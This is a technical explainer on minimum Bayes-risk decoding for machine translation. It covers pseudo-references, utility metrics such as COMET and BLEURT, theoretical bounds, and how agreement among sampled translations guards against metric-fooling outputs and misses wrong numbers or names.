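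With a good model, the pseudo-references can work better than a single human translation. For the larger model, Freitag and colleagues ranked all 1,000 candidates for each sentence by their BLEURT scores against a human reference. The candidate that MBR decoding selected without this reference had a median rank of 8. When they instead used a second human translation as the only reference for selection, the median rank was 18, probably because one translation reflects only one way of wording the sentence. The beam search output had a median rank of 181.

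These ranks depend on BLEURT, however, which was trained mainly on comparisons with human references. A pseudo-reference may contain errors or be unrelated to the source, and BLEURT may score candidates unpredictably against such a text. The newer version had extra training on artificial pairs, including random sentences, partly for this reason. Human translations averaged 0.68 against the pool of samples, while the selected machine translations averaged 0.74, so a professional's translation would often have lost if it had been a candidate.

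Replacing the full sum with a finite sample assumes that the sample is large enough and represents the distribution. Ancestral sampling gives an unbiased estimate of a candidate's expected utility under the model. Eikema and Aziz (2021) showed that nucleus sampling and beam search give biased estimates, and recommended using ancestral samples as pseudo-references.

Unbiased samples from the model do not necessarily represent human translations best, though. In *On the True Distribution Approximation of Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding*, Ohashi, Honda and colleagues (2024) used 100 candidates and 100 pseudo-references, and varied only how the pseudo-references were generated. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 gave the best COMET scores in all four translation directions, and beam search pseudo-references gave the worst. Excluding improbable tokens may remove text that no translator would write. The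 differences were small. For English to German, scores ranged from 87.4 to 87.8, compared with 86.1 for ordinary beam search output. COMET was also the utility function, so these scores may overstate the improvement.

Ohashi and colleagues also measured how far the human reference lay from the pseudo-references. They represented each text by its COMET scores against the candidates and averaged the distance from the human reference to its 50 nearest pseudo-references. Sampling methods with smaller distances tended to give better translations, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.94, although the comparison covered only six set-ups. When they averaged over all 100 pseudo-references, the correlations dropped to 0.37 or less. They suspect that outliers distorted this average. If so, a pool can contain some bad pseudo-references and still work well if the rest are close to what a human would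 write.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, combined the two replacements in one formula. They define regret as the difference in expected utility, under the human distribution, between the best translation and the selected one. With 95% probability, their bound comes to:

regret ≤ 5.2/√n + (36/n) × √(d log d) + 2W

Here n is the number of samples, d is the length of the vectors that represent sentences, and W is a distance between the human and model distributions. The first two terms come from the finite sample and shrink as n grows, but halving the first takes four times as many samples. The last term comes from the model and does not depend on n. In a further result, an imperfect utility adds another term that does not shrink with n.

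The bound shows how the error changes with n but gives little information about pools of realistic size. Regret can never exceed 1, but for vectors of length 768, a common size, the bound's middle term alone stays above 1 until n passes about 2,500. The proof also requires the utility to be a simple product of two sentence vectors, and Ichihara and colleagues note that COMET and MetricX do not meet this condition.

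### Utilities with and without the source

When BLEURT is the utility, the source sentence affects the result only through the samples. COMET also uses the source in every comparison, so *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) writes the utility as u(x, y, r), where x is the source.

The original paper, *COMET* (2020), describes a metric that encodes the source, the candidate and the reference as vectors s, h and r. It then joins six vectors into one: h, r, the element-by-element products h ⊙ s and h ⊙ r, and the absolute differences |h − s| and |h − r|. A small neural network converts the result into a score. In the paper's experiments, adding s by itself hardly helped, but combining it with the candidate brought the scores closer to human ratings.

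Unlike BLEURT, COMET uses the source text, so it may detect an error that most of the samples share. If most samples gave the parcel's departure date as 15 May instead of 14 May, BLEURT would have no information favouring the correct date, but COMET could compare each date with the German.

This also brings back some of the risk of QE reranking. Three of the six vectors, h, h ⊙ s and |h − s|, are the same for every pseudo-reference. If COMET misjudges how well a candidate matches the source, the error can therefore affect every comparison in the same direction, and a larger sample will not average it out.

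### Self-comparisons and repeated samples

When one pool supplies both the candidates and the pseudo-references, the usual formula also compares each candidate with itself. If identical texts score 1, the averages in the parcel example become 0.780 for A, 0.762 for B, 0.756 for C, 0.742 for D and 0.400 for E. The order stays the same because each candidate's total rises by the same amount. E's average rises the most because its other scores are the lowest, but the effect is smaller in larger pools. In a pool of 100, an outlier that averages 0.25 against the others would rise only to 0.2575.

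The bonus can differ between candidates because a metric that takes the source can give one a higher self-score than another. In a small pool, this could change the winner. An experiment by Ohashi and colleagues suggests that the effect is negligible with 100 samples. They compared using the same epsilon samples as both candidates and pseudo-references with drawing a fresh set for the pseudo-references, and the COMET scores differed by at most 0.03 points out of 100.

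Repeated samples can matter more. Suppose the parcel pool contains a second copy of B. If we leave out self-comparisons but count the copy, B's average becomes (1.00 + 0.90 + 0.86 + 0.80 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.762. A is now compared with B twice and averages 0.760, so B wins. A can still win if the utility scores identical texts slightly below 1. Freitag and colleagues found that BLEURT gave human translations an average of 0.963 when each was compared with itself. With that score for the copy, B would average 0.755, below A's 0.760.

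Freitag and colleagues kept repeated samples because repeats reflect the model's probabilities: a translation with twice the probability should appear about twice as often. Amrhein and Sennrich removed repeats so that a candidate could not win just by matching copies of itself, but keeping them did not affect their results. Repeats are rare in many pools anyway.

### Swapping the candidate and the pseudo-reference

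The parcel example used symmetric utilities, but many metrics give a different score when the candidate and reference are swapped. Suppose the candidate is "The parcel left", the reference is "The parcel left our warehouse on 14 May", and the metric is a version of BLEU that counts single words. All three candidate words appear in the reference, but the penalty for short candidates cuts the score from 1 to 0.19. With the texts swapped, three of the eight candidate words match and there is no penalty, so the score is 0.375. COMET is also asymmetric, because it compares the candidate with the source but doesn't compare the reference with the source.

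Standard MBR decoding uses only one direction, with the pseudo-reference as the reference. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) tests whether the other direction adds useful information. It first divides every utility in the table by the table's total. The results add up to 1, so the paper treats them as joint probabilities P(yᵢ, rⱼ) of candidates and pseudo-references, although they are not probabilities of real events.

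Each joint probability then splits into P(yᵢ | rⱼ) × P(rⱼ). The second factor, P(rⱼ), is the pseudo-reference's share of the total utility. In the parcel table, without self-comparisons, A's share as a pseudo-reference is 24% and E's is 8%. By Bayes' rule, the same joint probability also equals P(rⱼ | yᵢ) × P(yᵢ), and Sakai and colleagues calculate P(rⱼ | yᵢ) from the swapped utility, u(rⱼ, yᵢ). They multiply the two versions, take the square root, and give each factor an adjustable weight:

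score(yᵢ) = Σⱼ √( P(rⱼ | yᵢ)^α × P(yᵢ)^β × P(yᵢ | rⱼ)^γ × P(rⱼ)^δ )

The researchers treat standard MBR decoding as the case where α = β = 0 and γ = δ = 1, on the grounds that the square root does not affect the ranking. In fact it can, because the root is applied to each utility before summing. A candidate with utilities of 1 and 0 has a higher total than one with 0.45 and 0.45, but a lower total after taking roots. The difference is unlikely to matter when the utilities are as close together as those of A to D.

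They tested nine values of each weight, from 0 to 2, on translation between English and German, Japanese or Chinese, with 256 samples per sentence. The utilities were BLEU, chrF, COMET and BERTScore, which matches the word vectors of two texts. The effect of each weight depended mainly on the utility:

| Factor | Effect of a higher weight |
|---|---|
| P(rⱼ \| yᵢ), from the swapped utility | Worse results with BLEU and chrF, and with COMET above 0.25. Better results with BERTScore up to about 1.25 or 1.5 |
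| P(yᵢ), the candidate's own weight | Little change with COMET and BERTScore. Small gains with BLEU and chrF |
| P(yᵢ \| rⱼ), from the usual direction | Worse results above 1 for most utilities, but not BERTScore |
| P(rⱼ), the pseudo-reference's share | Steady gains with BLEU and BERTScore. Mixed results with chrF and COMET |

Summarisation and image captioning gave similar patterns with BERTScore, which suggests that the best weights depend more on the utility than on the task.

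The swapped direction therefore helped only with BERTScore. That metric is symmetric, meaning that swapping the texts does not change its score, so the gain cannot come from information in the other direction. It more likely comes from the way P(rⱼ | yᵢ) divides each utility by the candidate's total instead of the pseudo-reference's. Sakai and colleagues also describe chrF as symmetric, but it is symmetric only if it gives equal weight to the share of the candidate found in the reference and the share of the reference found in the candidate. The standard version gives more weight to the second.

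Adjusting the weights brought little practical benefit. The best weights for English to German on the 2022 WMT test raised the chrF score on the 2023 test from 50.05 to 50.18. The experiments used the same metrics to select and grade translations, with no human ratings, so even this small gain may not reflect better translations.

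## Why agreement among samples blocks some exploits

MBR decoding ranked candidate E last in the parcel example because E, a sentence about answering questions, resembles none of the other samples. But the utility is also a metric, and it can overrate a candidate just as a QE model can. Comparing the candidates with one another protects against only some of these errors.

### Similarity, bias and noise

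The utility of a candidate y against a pseudo-reference r has three parts:

u(y, r) = sim(y, r) + b(y) + e(y, r)

- The similarity, sim(y, r), is the score that a perfect metric would give the pair.
- The bias, b(y), is the amount by which the metric overrates y against every reference. If the metric favours fluent, polite sentences, E has a positive b.
- The noise, e(y, r), is the rest of the error, which is particular to the pair. The metric might underrate the match between "left" and "went out from", for example.

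The formula leaves out errors that depend only on r. These add the same amount to every candidate's average, so they cannot change which candidate wins.

Averaging over M pseudo-references reduces the standard deviation of the error in a candidate's score from σ to σ/√M, if the individual errors are independent and have mean zero. In the earlier QE example, σ was 0.03 and the pool held 100 equally good candidates, so the winner's score was about 0.075 too high. With the same σ for each comparison and 100 pseudo-references, the winner's average would be about 0.0075 too high.

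Real errors are not independent. The pseudo-references come from one model and share much of their wording, so the metric tends to repeat its mistakes. If any two errors for the same candidate have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their average is:

σ × √((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M)

This never falls below σ√ρ, however many pseudo-references the system uses, and the part of the error that averaging doesn't remove acts just like b. With ρ = 0.2, the winner's score in the example would be 0.034 too high, which is less than half the QE figure but more than four times the figure for independent errors.

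Averaging has no effect on b, so the similarity term has to outweigh it. E averages 0.250 and A averages 0.725, so E would need a b more than 0.475 above A's to win. In a large pool with only one such outlier, A's average would be close to 0.88 and E would need about 0.63. Candidate D, with the wrong date, needs only 0.047. Agreement therefore protects well against text unrelated to the source but poorly against a small error in an otherwise good translation.

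A QE model can also make an error as large as 0.475. In the example it made a larger one, giving E a score of 0.91 when E deserved a score near 0. But one such error is enough for QE reranking to choose E, while MBR decoding chooses E only if the metric overrates it against most of the pool.

Adding pseudo-references reduces the noise, but adding candidates raises the chance that one of them has a large b, just as a larger pool raises the winner's error in QE reranking. When one pool supplies both, enlarging it has both effects.

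Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, held the number of candidates at 256 and varied only the pseudo-references. They translated English into German with a 418-million-parameter model. These are their scores with BLEURT as the utility:

| Pseudo-references | BLEURT | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no MBR decoding) | 53.8 | 75.1 | 23.2 |
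| 4 | 59.2 | 76.3 | 20.5 |
| 32 | 60.9 | 77.1 | 21.6 |
| 256 | 61.1 | 77.2 | 21.8 |

Going from 4 to 32 pseudo-references raised all three scores, and going from 32 to 256 hardly changed them. A reduction in noise would produce this pattern. The BLEU score stayed 1.4 points below the baseline, so a shortage of pseudo-references does not explain the drop in BLEU. It may only reflect less common wording, but it could also reflect a bias in BLEURT.

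Soetedjo and colleagues attribute the overfitting to noise in the table of utilities. They remove the noise with singular value decomposition, which approximates a table by a few broad patterns. Keeping only the strongest pattern raised BLEU by 0.56 points, to 22.3, which is less than half of the 1.4 points lost. It also lowered BLEURT to 60.1. The method can remove scattered errors such as e, but it may well keep a bias that raises a candidate's whole row by the same amount, because such a bias is a broad pattern.

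Using several metrics could reduce b if their biases differ. In *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024) trained eight COMET models that differed only in their random starting point, and averaged their utilities. With 64 pseudo-references, the COMET score rose from 85.9 to 86.1 for English to German and from 87.5 to 87.6 for English to Russian. All eight models learned from the same ratings, so they probably share most of their biases, and grading with COMET would not reveal the shared ones.

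### How many exploits it takes

An exploit that appears many times in the pool can support itself, because its copies serve as pseudo-references for one another. Suppose a large pool contains only good translations and exploits, and exploits make up a share p of it. Two good translations have a utility of g against each other, two exploits have f, and a good translation and an exploit have c. The averages are then:

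- good translation: (1 − p)g + pc
- exploit: pf + (1 − p)c

The exploit wins when its average is higher, which simplifies to:

p / (1 − p) > (g − c) / (f − c)

In the parcel example, g is about 0.88 and c is 0.25. If the exploits are near-copies of one another, with f = 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.63 / 0.70 = 0.9, and the exploits win once they make up about 47% of the pool. They can win as a minority because correct translations differ in wording and so agree with one another slightly less than the exploits do.

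A bias b in favour of the exploits lowers the threshold further:

p > (g − c − b) / ((g − c) + (f − c))

The threshold depends heavily on how varied each group is:

| Situation | g | f | c | b | Share needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits are near-copies | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0 | 47% |
| Exploits are identical | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 | 46% |
| Exploits differ from one another | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 72% |
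| Good translations vary more | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0 | 33% |
| The metric overrates near-copies by 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 32% |

If the exploits are no more like one another than like the good translations, f equals c, and the exploits cannot win without b, however large their share of the samples. Hallucinations that take a different form in every sample fall into this case. A fixed phrase that the model falls back on is more dangerous. Any exploit is also more dangerous when the sentence has many acceptable translations, because g is lower and each good translation gets less support. A QE filter also changes p if it removes exploits and good translations at different rates.

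A larger pool makes QE reranking more likely to select an exploit but can make MBR decoding less likely to. Suppose an exploit makes up 30% of the model's output and the QE model scores it above every good translation. QE reranking selects it whenever it appears, which happens in 97% of pools of 10 and in practically every pool of 100. MBR decoding, with the values in the table's top row, selects it only if it fills at least 5 places out of 10 or 48 out of 100. This happens in about 15% of the smaller pools and 0.01% of the larger ones. If the exploit's share of the model's output is above the threshold, a larger pool makes MBR decoding more likely to select it.

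The calculation assumes that every candidate clearly belongs to one group. Near the threshold, a hybrid of the two can win instead. With exploits at 47% of the pool, candidates in both groups have an average utility of about 0.58, so a hybrid with a utility of 0.6 against each group would beat them both.

In a customer service example from *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025) use a prompt that asks for either a list of troubleshooting steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. MBR decoding with BLEURT selected a reply that combined them. The researchers also built 3,000 pools in which the candidates fell into groups by format, emotion or purpose. The output MBR decoding selected from the full pool matched the one it would have selected from that output's group alone in only 48% of cases with BLEURT and 36% with BERTScore.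 All of the groups were acceptable answers, and translations of one sentence usually vary less, but the result shows that the most central candidate may not represent any group well.

### Copies and hallucinations in translation models

Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, directly tested whether agreement rejects outliers. They expected MBR decoding to avoid outputs that are "probable, but quite different to other probable hypotheses", namely copies of the source sentence, hallucinations and translations that are too short.

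To study copies, they created different versions of the training data, replacing between 0.1% and 50% of the target sentences with copies of the source. They trained a model on each version and compared beam search with a width of 5 against MBR decoding with 100 samples. The utility was a version of chrF that weights precision and recall equally.

Beam search and MBR decoding performed about equally when the training data contained few copies. When copies made up 5% to 25% of the data, MBR decoding scored much higher, by more than 10 BLEU points for Arabic to German. With around 10% copies in the training data, about half of beam search's outputs were copies, compared with less than 10% of MBR decoding's.

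Beam search probably amplified the copies because all of a copy's probability is concentrated in a single string, which is also why the empty string can be a model's most probable output. In MBR decoding, a copy with a probability of 10% makes up only about a tenth of the pool, and the average utility of copies was much lower than that of the samples as a whole.

The threshold formula gives a rough estimate of when this protection should end. An Arabic copy shares almost no characters with a German translation, so c is close to 0, and identical copies have f = 1. If two correct translations score 0.5 against each other, copies win when they make up one third of the pool. This is consistent with Müller and Sennrich, who report the large advantage only for training rates up to 25%. However, they did not measure these similarities, and copies may not appear in the samples at exactly their training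 rate.

Müller and Sennrich studied hallucinations by training a German–English model on medical text and testing it on law, computing, subtitles and the Koran. MBR decoding scored higher than beam search in two of the four unfamiliar domains. It also produced fewer hallucinations than either beam search or single samples, and hallucinations in the sample pools had a lower average utility. An output counted as a hallucination only if its chrF score against the human translation was below 0.01, so the count leaves out translations that are partly right and partly invented. Both the utility and this definition rely on matching characters, which may make MBR decoding look better at catching hallucinations than it is.

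MBR decoding did not give better translations than beam search overall. On text like the training data, its scores approached those of beam search as the pool of samples grew but did not pass them.

The same experiments also show that averaging does not remove a bias in the utility. For German to French, human translations averaged 20.2 tokens and single samples 20.0. MBR outputs averaged 18.0 tokens when the utility was a version of chrF that emphasises precision, which favours short candidates, and 21.9 with a version that strongly emphasises recall, which favours long ones. Each candidate's score was an average over 100 comparisons, but all of them had the same length bias.

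All of these tests used beam search for comparison. They show that agreement can reject outputs that are rare in the pool and unlike the rest, but not whether a QE model would also reject them.

### What the theory assumes

The regret bound from Ichihara and colleagues contains a term, 2W, that depends on the distance between the human and model distributions. In the two-group example, this term gives almost the same threshold as the direct calculation.

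W is the smallest possible total of probability moved times distance moved when turning one distribution into the other. The distance between two outputs is the largest change in any candidate's utility when one output replaces the other as the reference. Suppose human translators write only good translations, while the model produces exploits with probability p and otherwise matches the humans. Replacing an exploit with a good translation as the reference has the largest effect on a candidate that is itself an exploit, which loses f − c = 0.70. W is therefore 0.70p, and with unlimited samples the bound is 1.40p.

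Selecting an exploit would lower expected utility against human references by g − c = 0.63. The bound rules out such a selection when 1.40p is below 0.63, or p is below 45%, compared with 47% from the direct calculation. This part of the proof does not require the utility to be a product of two sentence vectors, so it also covers COMET and MetricX.

A bound on regret assumes that the utility is right. Regret measures how far the selected output falls short according to the metric, so it misses any loss in quality that the metric overlooks. Ichihara and colleagues' bound for an imperfect utility adds a term 2dα, where d is the length of the sentence vectors and α is the largest error in them. With vectors of length 768, the bound gives no useful limit on regret unless α is below about 0.00065, because otherwise this term alone exceeds the maximum possible regret of 1. The bound also treats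 the model's distribution as a random sample of human translations, which leaves out copies and hallucinations.

Kamigaito and colleagues look at the errors in the averages instead. Their starting point is an identity from research on combining several predictors:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread around the average

Suppose a human would give a candidate 0.8, and its utilities against two pseudo-references are 0.6 and 0.9. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.025. The average utility is 0.75, with a squared error of 0.0025. Averaging removes most of the error because one utility is too low and the other too high. The reduction, 0.0225, equals the variance of the two utilities. If both utilities were 0.9, the variance would be zero and averaging would not reduce the error.

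The paper calls the average squared error "bias" and the spread "diversity", so its bias includes both b and e. Bias and diversity are linked, since comparisons that are all nearly correct must also be nearly equal. In experiments on translation, summarisation and image captioning, ancestral sampling usually gave the least accurate comparisons but sometimes the best outputs. The researchers attribute those outputs to its greater diversity.

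The researchers also ask whether adding samples always helps, which in general it may not. They prove that as the pool grows, the samples' information about the best candidate cannot decrease and each addition contributes less, provided that the samples are independent of one another once the best candidate is known. They consider this condition natural because the model generates each sample separately. But the samples still depend on the same model and source sentence. If the model misreads a word, the mistake is likely to appear in many samples, so finding it in one makes it more likely that the next one has it too.

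### Whether MBR decoding only optimises less

Agreement among samples may block some exploits without detecting them. MBR decoding favours typical outputs, so it may be safer simply because it stays close to what the model normally produces and searches less aggressively for a high score. If so, a weaker form of QE reranking might be just as safe.

The premise has good support. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) prove in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* that MBR decoding selects the output closest to the pool as a whole. They also sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 instructions and measured each response's distance from the centre of its pool. The correlation between this distance and average utility was between −0.57 and −0.85, depending on how many dimensions they used.

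Staying close to a model's usual outputs also protects against exploits in other settings. Jinnai and colleagues cite experiments on choosing responses with a reward model, which scores a language model's outputs much as a QE model scores translations. When a quarter of the reward model's training labels were wrong, choosing from more than 16 responses made the results worse. Choosing from fewer responses reduces this problem, but it also reduces the benefit of having several to choose from. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) is likewise based on the idea that outputs the language model rarely produces are more likely to be exploits.

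By one measure, however, MBR decoding optimises as strongly as QE reranking. With many pseudo-references, each possible output has a nearly fixed average utility, so MBR decoding returns the top-ranked of N samples, as QE reranking does, but uses a different ranking. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far a selector moves from the model's own distribution. For any fixed ranking without ties, it equals ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.6 for N = 100, so it is the same for both selectors. MBR decoding stays closer to the model only in the sense that its outputs resemble the other samples.

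The hallucination result is also hard to explain by weaker optimisation alone. A single random sample involves no optimisation, so if MBR decoding were safer than other methods only because it optimised less, its hallucination rate could fall towards that of single samples but not below it. Müller and Sennrich found that it was below, so the similarity term must have rejected some hallucinations. The copy experiment is less informative. With copies in 10% of the training data, roughly 10% of single samples would be copies too, so a rate below 10% for MBR decoding could mean little more than that it avoided amplifying copies as beam search does.

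Jinnai and colleagues tried two ways of restraining a reward model when choosing among the same responses. A penalty based on KL divergence, which discourages outputs that are improbable under the language model, did not improve on the reward model alone in most cases, but adding each response's average similarity to the others did. This suggests that resemblance to the other samples carries information that probability does not. The evidence is indirect because the outputs were answers to instructions, not translations, and were judged by a stronger reward model instead of a person. The researchers also note that KL divergence is hard to estimate from 128 samples, which may be why the KL penalty failed.

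A direct test would compare QE reranking and MBR decoding at equal selection strength. Both would choose from the same pools, with the pool size varied for each method, and human judges would rate the selected translations and mark the exploits. If MBR decoding selected fewer exploits than QE reranking at the same average quality, weaker selection could not fully explain the difference. If the exploit rates matched, QE reranking with a smaller pool would avoid exploits as well as MBR decoding does.

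Farinhas, de Souza and Martins (2023) come close to this design in *An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models*. They applied CometKiwi reranking and MBR decoding with COMET to the same ChatGPT translations, in pools of 5, 20 and 50. For English to German, QE reranking with 50 candidates and MBR decoding with 20 had almost identical BLEURT scores, 78.06 and 78.09. Counting the exploits in those two sets of outputs would be more informative than comparing the selectors at the same pool size. But ChatGPT's German may contain too few exploits for a clear result, so a weaker model or a less common language would be better.

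For a sharper test, an experimenter could add near-copies of one exploit to each pool and raise their share from 1% to 60%. A selector that was close to random sampling would return the exploit about as often as it appeared in the pool. A selector based on agreement should return almost no exploits at low shares, then suddenly return many more at a threshold that the experimenter could calculate in advance from the measured values of g, f and c.

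## Errors that agreement does not catch

Candidate D in the parcel example matches candidate A word for word, except that it gives the date as 15 May instead of 14 May. MBR decoding ranked it below A only because the invented utility lowered its scores slightly for the wrong date. Agreement would not help if the metric ignored dates, or if most of the samples had the same wrong date. A metric can also favour one style of writing in every comparison. QE reranking avoids some of these failures because it compares each candidate directly with the source.

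### Wrong numbers and names

Suppose dates have no effect on the utility. A and D then score 1 against each other, and both score 0.90 against B, 0.88 against C and 0.25 against E. Each averages 0.758, ahead of B at 0.728 and C at 0.718. The system has to break the tie arbitrarily, even though three candidates have 14 May and only one has 15 May. In a large pool, small differences in wording would decide the winner. If a tenth of the samples had a wrong date, and the date had nothing to do with the wording, about a tenth of the translations selected by MBR decoding would also have a wrong date, the same rate as with random sampling.

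Amrhein and Sennrich found a blind spot like this in COMET. They trained German-to-English and English-to-German models on about 5.6 million sentence pairs. For each of roughly 1,000 test sentences per direction, they drew 100 ancestral samples and used them as both candidates and pseudo-references. They tried two versions of COMET as the utility, one from 2020 trained on overall quality ratings and one from 2021 trained on MQM scores.

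In one German sentence, a musician called Green leaves his band in 1970. MBR decoding with chrF++ selected a translation with the right year, but with COMET it selected "Green left the band in 1980". In another example, MBR decoding with COMET selected a German translation that misspelled the Algerian president's name, Tebboune, as "Tebboene". Amrhein and Sennrich saw several such cases in which most of the samples had the correct number or name.

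They then measured how often this happened. For numbers, a program compared each translation with the source. For people's names, it compared the translation with a human reference. The F1 score combines the share of items in the translation that have a match with the share of expected items that appear in the translation:

| Translation | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
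|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 93.2 | 93.5 | – | – |
| Second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with COMET (2020) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET (2021) | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
| MBR with retrained COMET | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

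Human translations score below 100 because the program counts some correct translations as errors, such as "15:00" for "3 pm". Amrhein and Sennrich therefore checked the number mismatches by hand. About 3% of all numbers were correct but counted as errors, whichever utility they used. Real errors made up 4.4% of all numbers with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 COMET model and 16.6% with the 2021 model.

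Beam search did better than every form of MBR decoding on numbers and names. Ancestral sampling sometimes picks an improbable digit, so the pool contains errors that beam search would rarely make. Epsilon sampling might exclude some of these errors, but not when the translation model gives the wrong digit a substantial probability.

To find out how much COMET penalises these errors, Amrhein and Sennrich took a human translation, changed one detail and recalculated its average utility against the same 100 samples. These are the changes in score with the 2020 model:

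| Change to the translation | German–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| One digit of a number replaced | −0.024 | −0.011 |
| Whole number replaced | −0.064 | −0.040 |
| Whole name replaced | −0.122 | −0.103 |
| One letter of an ordinary noun replaced | −0.270 | −0.180 |
| Whole noun replaced | −0.320 | −0.347 |
| Copy of the source instead | −0.593 | −1.449 |
| Unrelated sentence instead | −1.277 | −1.560 |

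A misspelled noun lowered the score more than ten times as much as a wrong digit, although a reader can usually understand a misspelled word and has no way to notice that a year is wrong. The average absolute difference between the scores of two human translations of the same sentence was 0.111. A wrong digit therefore affected the score much less than an ordinary difference in wording, and a candidate with the wrong number could easily be chosen.

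By contrast, BLEU penalised changes to numbers and names more than changes to nouns. chrF++ penalised changes to names the most and treated numbers and nouns about equally.

COMET's weakness with numbers lies in the metric itself and is not just a result of poor pseudo-references, although COMET was not designed to compare one sample with another. Amrhein and Sennrich repeated the sensitivity test with two human translations as the references and altered beam search outputs as the candidates. The average penalty for a changed number rose from 0.037 to 0.068, but the penalty for a changed noun also rose, from 0.232 to 0.360, so COMET still penalized number changes far less than noun changes.

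Pseudo-references made the 2021 model's results worse. When that model instead selected the sample closest to the human translations, its F1 score for numbers rose from 82.4 to 91.4 for German to English and from 77.1 to 86.0 for English to German. The 2020 model's scores hardly changed.

#### Retraining on artificial errors

COMET's training data may have contained too few examples of wrong numbers and names. Amrhein and Sennrich created about 61,000 more by altering a number or name in real system outputs and lowering the human rating by a fixed penalty. They added these to 640,000 real examples and retrained the 2020 model. They tried penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on the standardised rating scale, and the largest worked best.

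With the largest penalty, the average drop in score for a changed number grew from 0.037 to 0.393, slightly more than the drop for a changed noun. The model's agreement with human ratings of whole systems stayed about the same. But the selected translations improved much less. The F1 score for numbers rose by 2.3 points for German to English and 1.0 for English to German, and all four scores in the table remained below those of beam search.

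Part of the reason may be that real samples differ in many ways at once, whereas the sensitivity test changes one detail in a good translation. A sample with the right number may therefore have worse errors elsewhere. Replacing a single digit also still lowered the score less than replacing a letter in a noun. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the pretrained language model inside COMET represents different numbers, and different rare names, with very similar vectors, which would leave later training little information for telling them apart. The gain was largest when artificial examples made up about 10% of the data, and adding more did not help.

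These results cover one language pair and two old versions of COMET, so newer metrics may be better or worse at detecting wrong numbers. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), in *ACES*, built a broader test set for finding such weaknesses. It covers 68 kinds of error, from changed characters to mistakes that take knowledge of the world to spot. They recommend that developers combine metrics with different strengths and give the source more weight. *ACES* (2023) describes the test set for that year's WMT contest, which has 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs.

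A team choosing a utility can run the sensitivity test on its own language pair. The most useful comparison is between the penalty for a wrong digit and the typical difference in score between two correct translations. If the penalty is much smaller than that difference, the system needs a separate check for numbers.

### Errors that most samples share

A metric that notices an error can still select it if the error is common in the pool. Let p be the share of samples that misread the source in the same way. Suppose that a mismatch between a candidate and a pseudo-reference lowers the utility by δ, and that a mismatch between a candidate and the source lowers it by β. If the candidates are otherwise equal, their average losses are:

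- correct candidate: pδ
- misread candidate: (1 − p)δ + β

The correct candidate wins when β > (2p − 1)δ. BLEURT does not use the source, so β is 0 and a correct candidate wins only if more than half of the samples share its reading. If 80% of samples share the error (p = 0.8) and δ is 0.05, β has to exceed 0.03. If β is at least as large as δ, a correct candidate can win however rare it is. A QE score depends on β but not on δ, so the number of samples that share an error does not affect it. QE selection still requires a correct candidate in the pool and a QE model that scores it above the candidates with the error.

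Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give an example that may show a shared error. They drew 128 translations of each sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. In one Chinese text, a customer calls to ask whether an order has shipped. The next sentence says that the seller answered "not yet" and could ship it in the afternoon. The selectors gave different versions of "not yet":

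| Selector | Version of "not yet" | MQM accuracy errors | MetricX error score | CometKiwi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | "not yet" | 0 | 0.659 | 0.83 |
| MBR with MetricX or xCOMET | "don't have it in stock yet" | 10 | 0.259 | 0.70 |
| MBR with COMET | "not yet" | 0 | 0.981 | 0.86 |
| QE reranking with MetricX | "hadn't shipped it" | 0 | 0.438 | 0.78 |
| QE reranking with CometKiwi | "was not ready yet" | 0 | 0.264 | 0.87 |

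The claim about stock is invented. The human rater gave the translation 10 penalty points for accuracy, equivalent to two major errors, yet it had the best MetricX score in the table. CometKiwi, which uses the source, gave it the lowest score of the five.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that a utility such as MetricX, which they used to compare candidates only with pseudo-references, will favour a fluent hallucination that appears in many of those pseudo-references. The formula above supports this reasoning, but the example does not show that this happened. Kovacs and colleagues do not report how many of the 128 samples said that the item was out of stock. The MetricX scores in the table use a human reference, so the metric overrated this translation even when it was not comparing it with the other samples. xCOMET, which uses the source as well as a reference, led to the same choice.

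A blind spot in the metric could therefore explain the example as well as a shared error could. "Not yet" and "not in stock yet" both fit a sentence about shipping later, and a metric that scores the sentence alone does not use the customer's question. Counting the samples that contain the invented claim would help distinguish the two explanations. A more direct test would be to rerun the selection without the other samples that contain the claim. If MetricX still gave it the highest average, a shared error would not be the cause.

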